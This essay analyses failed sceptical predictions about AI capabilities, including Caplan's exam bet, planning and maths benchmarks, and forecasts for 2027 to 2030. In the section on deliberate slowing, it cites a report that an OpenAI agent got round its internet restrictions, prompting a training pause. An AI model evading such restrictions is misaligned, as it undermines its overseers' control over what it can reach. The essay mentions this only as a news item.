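GPT-4 came out in March and scored 73 on the same exam, an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B within three years, and an equal mix of As and Bs by 2029. He first suspected that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his blog. In April he gave it an exam from a new course with no past exams, and it got the highest mark in the class, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

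Caplan did not concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If an AI has a chance *p* of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, then:

chance of at least five As in six exams = 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

An equal mix of As and Bs means *p* = 0.5, which gives Barnett an 11% chance of winning. At *p* = 0.9, Caplan has an 11% chance, so one model release had almost exactly reversed the odds.

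In 2022 Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made a sceptical bet of their own, offering even odds that "no more than one" of several milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. According to the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the milestones included a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. In a comment there, one of the two admitted that his timelines "were simply too long" and that he expected to lose.

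### Planning

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as restacking blocks in a given order. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University tested GPT-3 on such problems in 2022, and later GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with poor results, as he describes in Communications of the ACM. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he concluded in 2023 that nothing in how these models are trained and used "would seem to suggest remotely" that they can do principled reasoning.

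In 2024 researchers at his university tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The Decoder reports that it solved 97.8% of their 600 block-stacking problems. The problems were small, with at most five blocks and a shortest plan of at most 16 steps.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, made the test much harder. They generated 360 new problems in eight areas, some with hundreds of blocks, and did not let the models use tools. A separate program checked every plan. They also replaced meaningful names with random strings so that a model could not rely on knowing what a truck or a block is. The table includes newer models the team added in 2026.

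| System | Problems solved | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini often recognised the well-known puzzle behind the random strings, so memory may have helped. But in the four areas it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems when the names changed.

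The result counted any valid plan, however long, and conventional programs keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one. They also run on a single processor, often in seconds, while language models need large clusters of chips. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) still called the models' capacity for planning unclear, and tested it on a sliding-tile puzzle. Kambhampati's claim has therefore failed for finding a workable plan, but not for finding the shortest one.

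### Tests that looked safe for years

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when no model could solve more than 2% of its problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought that the only way to solve such problems in the near term without a real expert was to pair a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, with AI and algebra software. The mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls a feeling that the test would be "safe for years" and that scores would not pass 5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 25%.

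Epoch AI then added a harder set, Tier 4, and described some of its problems as "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026). That paper's own system of agents solved 23 of 48 problems in May 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September, 14 months after the forecast, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The forecast was not strictly wrong, because Epoch AI wrote only "potentially", but the problems were solved much sooner than it suggested.

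Two other tests from early 2025 had similar reputations. ARC-AGI-2 is the set of visual puzzles that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed almost completely. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge in many subjects. The later scores in the table for both tests are the ones Google announced for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Released | Best score at release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
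| FrontierMath, original set | November 2024 | under 2% | about 41% at the end of 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | 44% without tools in early 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 77% in early 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 48% in May 2026, 98% in September 2026 |

ARC-AGI-2 and Tier 4 each went from almost unsolved to about half solved in about a year or less. Humanity's Last Exam lasted longer. The paper introducing it said that models could plausibly score above 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early for models without tools.

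Part of FrontierMath's early difficulty came from faulty problems. Epoch AI's reviewers originally estimated that one problem in 20 contained an error, but a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

### Claims that are still open

Epoch AI also interviewed four mathematicians in late 2024. Asked whether AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years, Tao replied, "I don't see that happening." That period ends in 2027 or 2028. The evidence since then is mixed. In 2026 Epoch AI published 49 problems that no person had solved. Yang-Hui He reports that by the autumn AI had solved five of them alone, and people working with AI had solved another five. Tao could reply that people chose and posed the problems, which is a large part of research.

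The oldest claim in the next table is from 2019, when Gary Marcus argued that large language models lack robust "world models", meaning internal pictures of how events unfold. He stands by this "100% even today" in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*.

| Claim | Date | A fair test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: no robust world models | 2019 | none agreed | disputed |
| LeCun: a text model will never learn that the object moves | 2022 | new questions of the same kind for a text-only model | wrong about the example |
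| Barnett and Besiroglu: at most one milestone by 2026 | 2022 | the listed milestones | very likely lost |
| Caplan: no As on five of six exams by January 2029 | 2023 | Caplan's own marking, with an appeal | open, likely to lose |
| Kambhampati: no principled reasoning | 2023 | new planning problems with meaningless names | wrong about valid plans, not about shortest plans |
| Tao: no unassisted research in three to four years | 2024 | a publishable result without human guidance | not yet due |
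| Epoch AI: some Tier 4 problems may last decades | 2025 | the problems themselves | not strictly wrong, because it was hedged, but AI had solved them all within 14 months |

### What went wrong

Several of these people judged AI by a model that was about to become obsolete. Caplan gave ChatGPT a D two months before GPT-4 came out. That grade measured how good one model was, but not how fast models were improving.

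Test writers can build the same mistake into a benchmark. Epoch AI asked mathematicians to strengthen their Tier 4 problems against current AI strategies, and judges considered which problems would resist AI. Suppose a model can solve 600 of 1,000 candidate questions and the organisers keep only the other 400. The model scores zero on the finished test. A successor that can solve 750 of the candidate questions, including the same 600, scores 37.5%. The published score rises by 37.5 percentage points, although the share of candidate questions solved rose by only 15. A near-zero starting score is partly a result of how the organisers chose the questions.

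Sceptics also treated a missing ability as a limit of the whole method. Yang-Hui He gives the example of asking ChatGPT for the seventh digit of 23/145. It used to guess, with about a one-in-ten chance of being right, while a current system passes the calculation to a program that can do arithmetic. He also attributes progress to longer computation per question, agents that check each other's work, and training on problems with checkable answers. In planning, the jump from 20 solved problems to 205 came between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning was the likely cause. Someone who said in 2023 that language models could not plan was roughly right about the models of that time, but could not have known what the next training method would add.

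Developers then train for whatever people measure. Problems whose answers a program can check make good test questions and, for the same reason, good training material. OpenAI paid for 300 of the FrontierMath questions and had access to most of the solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI withheld. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, though readers have to take that agreement on trust. But leaked answers can't explain the whole pattern, because Caplan's second exam was new, Corrêa and colleagues generated fresh problems, and Epoch AI tested the *AI co-mathematician* system without showing its developers the questions.

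People also underestimate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, showed people the start of a rapidly growing series and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often, two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. If a quantity doubles every four months, an estimate ten times too low is about 13 months behind.

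That experiment may not describe the experts well, since some of them never tried to extend a trend. The bettor who expected to lose wrote that he "didn't realize that extrapolating past trends" already pointed to defeat unless progress slowed a lot. In 2020 the researcher Christian Szegedy did extrapolate. He noted that computers had passed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and suggested they would do the same at theorem proving by 2030. Yang-Hui He says his colleagues thought this was a joke, because it rested on two data points.

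Predicting that things will stay as they are works well in some fields but not in others. If a government has a 2% chance of dropping a policy in any month, a forecaster who predicts no change over six months will be right 89% of the time. But if a record doubles every four months, a forecaster who predicts that it will not double in six months will nearly always be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, a no-change rule did well overall but not on the MATH benchmark.

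Caplan's 95% base rate for disappointing technologies is a version of this rule. A reader of *AI Bet!* objected that someone who always answers "no" will usually be right but will miss every technology that transforms the world. The Brier score would not reveal this problem, because a forecaster who gives every new technology a 5% chance, when 5% do succeed, scores an excellent 0.05.

The base rate was a reasonable starting point, but it needed to be revised in light of evidence. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. If an A in March 2023 was, say, 25 times as likely if AI was one of the exceptions, the odds become 25 to 19, or about 57%. Caplan changed his mind within three months of making the bet.

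### Are such claims overturned more often than others?

The mathematician Richard Borcherds told Epoch AI that strong chess players had once assured him computers would never understand certain things about chess, but that computers kept getting better. He expects the same in mathematics. Stories like this are persuasive but are poor evidence of how often sceptics are wrong.

A claim that AI will never do something can be settled only by being proved false, so a list of settled "never" claims will contain only failures. People are also more likely to remember the claims that failed. Suppose that sceptics make 100 claims and AI overturns 30 of them. If people remember 24 of those 30 but only seven of the 70 that held, 77% of the claims they remember are failures. Most of the seven claims above are well known because AI made fast progress on them, so they have the same bias.

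A fairer sample would consist of claims that someone wrote down and dated before the outcomes were known. Cotra's predictions for 2026 are a small example. By August, AI had arguably done one of the five tasks she thought unlikely. In the larger Metaculus tournament, Prieto found no general tendency to underestimate progress. But in 2022, superforecasters thought a gold-standard result at the mathematical olympiad very unlikely. Forecasters do seem too sceptical about tests that companies can train for, but these records don't show that most negative predictions about AI fail.

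Predictions of what AI will do also fail. For example, AI was not writing 90% of the industry's code by September 2025. Karpathy's more cautious view that dependable agents will take a decade has not been refuted.

Some gaps in AI capability have lasted. In 2024 Yang-Hui He and a colleague reported the "Birch Test" for mathematical discovery by AI. To pass, an AI must produce a conjecture without human steering, state it precisely, and make it interesting and hard enough for mathematicians to work on. By the autumn of 2026 Yang-Hui He knew of no major conjecture that had passed. That describes only what AI has done so far, and predicting from it that AI will never pass would repeat the mistake of earlier predictions.

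### Does passing the test refute the claim?

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. FrontierMath problems require a single exact answer, often a very long number, so that a program can mark it, and nobody checks the reasoning. After scores on Tier 4 passed 90%, Yang-Hui He wrote that AI can solve the typical well-defined research problem nine times in ten. That seems overstated given his own figures for unsolved problems, which show that AI, with or without human help, had solved ten of 49, and only two of the 18 that experts had rated as "solid" results. The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because some of the unsolved problems may have no reachable solution, while every Tier 4 problem had a known answer.

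Sceptics often reply that they never denied that AI could do what the benchmark measures. Marcus says that his examples of silly answers from GPT-2 were symptoms, and that his actual claim was about world models. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he and Ernest Davis argue that the trend in task length on METR's chart cannot be used to predict which questions AI will be able to answer, or when. They add that developers have probably produced a lot of extra training data for software benchmarks, so progress may be slower where answers are harder to check.

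The reply is reasonable when the sceptic said beforehand what would count against the underlying claim. Kambhampati's group had done so by using problems with meaningless names to separate reasoning from familiarity, and early models failed almost completely. When Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the best conventional program on such problems, the result counted against the underlying claim as well as the benchmark prediction. Marcus's claim about world models has no comparable test, so new results can't count for or against it. It may be right, but a forecaster can't use it to predict what agents will fail at next year.

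### How to write a claim that can be scored

The bet between Caplan and Barnett is a good example of how to state such a prediction. It has a deadline, a pass mark and a limit of one attempt per exam. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, who can replace the exam. The bet mainly lacks a statement of what an A would show. One reader pointed out that passing exams is not economically useful, and suggested betting on work that people pay for.

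The remaining gap in planning could become a claim of this kind:

"By 31 December 2028, no language model working without tools will find a shortest plan for at least half of 360 newly generated problems, all of which a conventional program has already solved. I give this a 70% chance."

The deadline makes it possible to prove the sceptic right, which a prediction of "never" does not. The claim rules out tools because a model could otherwise pass by running a conventional planner, without showing any ability of its own. New problems prevent memorisation, and the conventional program determines the shortest plan. The claim should also limit the computation per problem, or a company could pass by spending a million dollars on each one. The 70% lets others compare the sceptic's forecast with those of people who expect faster progress.

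The sceptic should also write down what passing the test would show. If the sceptic would still not count a model that finds shortest plans as reasoning, the sceptic's claim is about something other than planning and needs a different test.

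## What is forecast for 2027 to 2030, and why do forecasters disagree?

Most forecasts that extend to 2030 give a date for a milestone, such as an AI system that can replace a company's researchers. The central estimates range from 2027 to 2050. They differ partly because forecasters are dating different milestones and partly because they disagree about how progress works. Evidence from 2027 should narrow some of those disagreements.

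The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028.

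Other forecasters give later dates for broader milestones. In July 2026, Metaculus's median date for the "first general AI system" was later than its median for "weakly general AI". Scott Alexander gives his own dates in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest dates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
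|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | None stated separately |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% for 2027 | None stated |
| OpenAI | Current in November 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, without a probability |
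| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 | None stated |
| Scott Alexander | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, median 2034 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Published June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | Arrival before 2100 |
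| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | Arrival before 2100 |

The condition in the last row matters. The experts' median chance of reaching the milestone before 2100 was 80%, and half of that falls before 2050. Their answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. (This is rough, because it combines two medians.)

According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now months away. The essay put the chance of this at about 6%. In October 2026 people were still doing most of Anthropic's research, with help from AI, so the company will probably miss that date.

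### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates often enough to show a pattern. The table gives the medians of two of its forecasters.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029 | Automated coder: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 | Automated coder: mid-2030 |
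| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: end of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher: about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Astral Codex Ten reports that Kokotajlo's median date for one had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while he was writing *AI 2027*. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives Lifland's first date and a median of 2033 for the forecasters at FutureSearch. The dates for the automated coder come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

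The table understates the change in 2026 because the forecast dates got earlier even though the milestone got harder. The milestone changed from an AI system that replaces programmers to one that replaces researchers, which has to do more.

The forecast dates moved later at the end of 2025 and earlier in November 2026, both times largely because forecasters changed their estimates of how much AI would speed up research. The model rebuilt in December 2025 forecast an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese trade press article. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, and attributes much of the delay to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before that point. METR's findings at Anthropic then contradicted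 those lower expectations.

The Metaculus forecast has moved mostly earlier, from about 2070 in 2020 to October 2032 in July 2026. Forecasters who weigh new evidence properly should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they reacted too little each time. thezvi similarly complains about November 2026 that many people were correcting a failure to revise earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described this pace. But thezvi also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility.

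The most extreme statements don't include a numerical probability. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who lost the olympiad bet because he expected slower progress. He now sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier and says most people in the field still expect such risks in a few years.

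### What the milestone has to do

Metaculus's two medians from the same day are four years apart, which gives a rough measure of how much the definition matters.

The word "every" in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition probably adds more to the gap between forecasts. Suppose that AI overtakes the best professionals in 100 occupations, at a rate of five a year from the start of 2028. It would overtake them in half the occupations by the end of 2037 and in all of them by the end of 2047. Two forecasters who both expected this would give dates ten years apart if one were asked about "half" and the other about "every".

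The AI Futures Project has also changed how it defines its milestones. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a superhuman AI researcher does the job of the best human researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The November definition is instead based on which workforce a company would prefer. Similarly, an automated coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

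Defining an automated coder by a company's preference, rather than by a list of skills, accounts for its strengths and weaknesses together. But no company will actually have to choose between its software engineers and its coding agents, so the preference has to be measured by asking people. The closest public figure comes from OpenAI staff, who would have traded 40% of headcount for three months with their coding agents. In a separate question, they would have traded 30% of computing power. For an AI to count as an automated coder, the answer would have to be 100% of software engineers.

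### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of them simple extrapolations.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
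| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple feedback model | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These results agree closely, but they share much of their evidence. Several use data from Anthropic, and the forecasters name METR's report as their biggest single source. If that report overstates AI's contribution, that one error makes several of the dates too early.

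In the last method, the forecasters run the model many times with different settings, discard every run in which AI is not speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, and take the median date from the rest. Fewer than 4% of runs reach that speed-up even in the most aggressive version, so the remaining runs combine settings that the forecasters had considered unlikely. If the model is wrong in some other way, these runs may be a poor guide to what comes next.

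The result also depends on which observations the runs must match. When the forecasters required a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well, the dates moved later, because that speed-up implies slower growth than in a typical surviving run. METR's low estimate for Anthropic, a pace of 1.3 with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, implies a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2 in November.

Outsiders can't determine how large the speed-up is while Anthropic withholds most of the evidence. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra saying the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Some may come soon, as Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access and, according to ETV Bharat, has promised a report with its own analysis.

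### Whether faster research compounds

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes early automation of research from an intelligence explosion. AI could take over research in 2027 without progress accelerating much afterwards if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself without more computing power. Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for an explosion.

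Alexander says this is so hard to forecast because progress depends on both research talent and compute, and nobody has seen what happens when there is far more talent than compute. He thinks the loop could fizzle out for lack of compute or "go vertical".

METR studied only Anthropic, so its estimate doesn't show whether other companies are speeding up too. *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases, and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months. His statement shows what Google's management believes, but he gave no figure to compare with METR's estimate.

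The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a public test of whether AI progress is speeding up across the field. The best score was 167 in September 2026. It would reach about 186 by the end of 2027 at 15 points a year, or about 205 at twice that pace. A score near 186 would count against a speed-up, while a score near 205 would show one, though it might not be compounding. Evidence of compounding would also require a clearly larger gain in the second half of 2027 than in the first, without a matching jump in computing power.

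### Whether gains on checkable tasks spread to judgement

Agents do best on work that a program can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* singles out software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, and among these, the ones that need few new ideas. The author raised his expectations after several models in a row beat his predictions. He had also seen agents complete very large tasks of this kind with only moderately sophisticated scaffolds.

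An automated researcher also needs research taste. In the typical run that passes the AI Futures Project's filter, AI's taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. This fits poorly with METR's November test, in which staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. However, METR's staff might also reject most evaluations designed by a median researcher, so the conflict isn't conclusive.

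METR could find out by repeating the test in late 2027 with people's designs mixed in, without telling the judges which are which. If the judges accept agents' designs at least half as often as people's, that would favour those who expect gains to spread. If they still accept almost none of the agents' designs but a much larger share of people's, that would favour the sceptics.

Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is large and growing. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks agents can do by a factor of more than 100. Whether the gap is growing matters most, because with a fixed gap, agents' ability to do real work would still follow the benchmark trend, only later.

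His figure for OpenAI's own research can test this. The 80% horizon there was about 16 minutes in October 2026. If it doubles every four months, it will be about three hours by the end of 2027. If it doubles every 19 months, as OpenAI's success rates from March to October roughly imply, it will be about 27 minutes. Even a noisy measurement could distinguish the two results, provided that OpenAI keeps publishing its records and the mix of tasks stays similar.

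### Whether compute and money keep growing

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate continued from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, capacity would grow about 116-fold.

Even if a dollar bought four times as much computing in 2030 as in 2026, and chips became four times as energy-efficient, that capacity would cost 29 times as much as today's and use 29 times as much electricity. Companies would need the money, power and chip factories at the same time, since a shortage of any one would hold back the rest. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of compute around 2028.

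Toby Ord wrote in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason to expect slowing is that companies can't keep shifting computing power from other training to reinforcement learning. Epoch's figure is evidence that capacity is still growing quickly, but it doesn't show that investors will pay for three more years of the same growth.

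Todd, by contrast, expected in March 2025 that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training on text, reinforcement learning, more computation per question, and better scaffolds. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he judges that all four have done so thus far, but the forecast has two years left to run.

A slowdown in compute growth would lower the forecasts for 2030. If training compute and better algorithms contribute equally to growth in the time horizon, and compute takes twice as long to double from the start of 2028, a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every 5.3 months. By the end of 2030 it would have doubled 6.75 times instead of nine, leaving it about a fifth as long as it would have been without the slowdown. Slower growth in experiments would probably slow algorithmic progress too, and shorten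 the horizon further.

This disagreement also affects how people read METR's report. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration should fade when spending growth slows.

If AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold during 2027, Ord's date for the slowdown will look too early, at least for compute. Growth of twofold or less would support his date.

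### How fast firms adopt what exists

Alexander forecasts adoption separately from capability. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between the first AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Adding ten years to his median date for the first such AI gives a date of around 2044 for AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs, though this is approximate because medians don't add exactly.

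He compares AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He allows for a shorter gap with AI because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage. AI good enough to organise its own adoption could shorten the gap further, while regulation could lengthen it.

Observer argues that even if all AI progress stopped, institutions would need more than a decade to absorb the systems they already have. Its Walmart example shows how much adoption depends on the product. A trial of shopping through ChatGPT had disappointing results, but about half of the users of Walmart's app had tried the assistant inside it. Those who had tried it placed orders 35% larger than other people's, though keener shoppers may be more likely to try an assistant.

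Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, but it is the public measure reported most regularly. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached a rate of $100 billion a year in July 2026. That rate would reach about $470 billion by the end of 2027 if it tripled every year, or about $270 billion if it doubled. A rate above $470 billion would favour forecasts of fast adoption, and one below $270 billion would favour forecasts of a long gap between capability and adoption. Low revenue would also make it harder to pay for the next data centres, so slow adoption could slow progress in capability.

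### Deliberate slowing

Some of the earliest dates assume that nobody chooses to slow down. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, which supplied the dates behind *AI 2027*, excluded any slowdown by governments or companies. The November forecast has a similar condition. Companies did pause in 2026, so this condition matters more than it seemed to in 2025.

OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic wrote in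 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Pauses of this length hardly change a forecast for 2030. At one doubling every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave the time horizon about 8% shorter than it would otherwise be, while stopping for a year would cut it to an eighth. The pauses of 2026 covered only part of the companies' work, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Moving staff to safety work may have a more lasting effect. OpenAI reports that the documented working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, through hiring and transfers.

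A longer slowdown is possible but disputed. After Dario Amodei called for one in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Amodei has since set out what he wants from legislation, and OpenAI will allow some form of outside evaluators inside the company, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has proposed measuring the pace by tracking perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) in models that have had only their initial training.

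Two people who agree can seem to disagree if only one of them includes the possibility of a slowdown in their forecast. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. Someone who accepts these numbers could call the milestone "likely" if nobody slows down, while someone else who accepts them could put its overall chance under 50%. This may explain part of the difference between the AI Futures Project and thezvi.

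The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, according to the project's blog. If its warnings help bring about a long pause, nobody will be able to tell whether its forecast for 2027 was right. If companies pause for only a few weeks and the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecasters could blame the pauses. Setting a threshold now would prevent this. For example, the condition could count as unmet only if at least two leading companies stop their largest training runs for three months or more during 2027. Otherwise, the forecast would count as wrong if no superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of the year.
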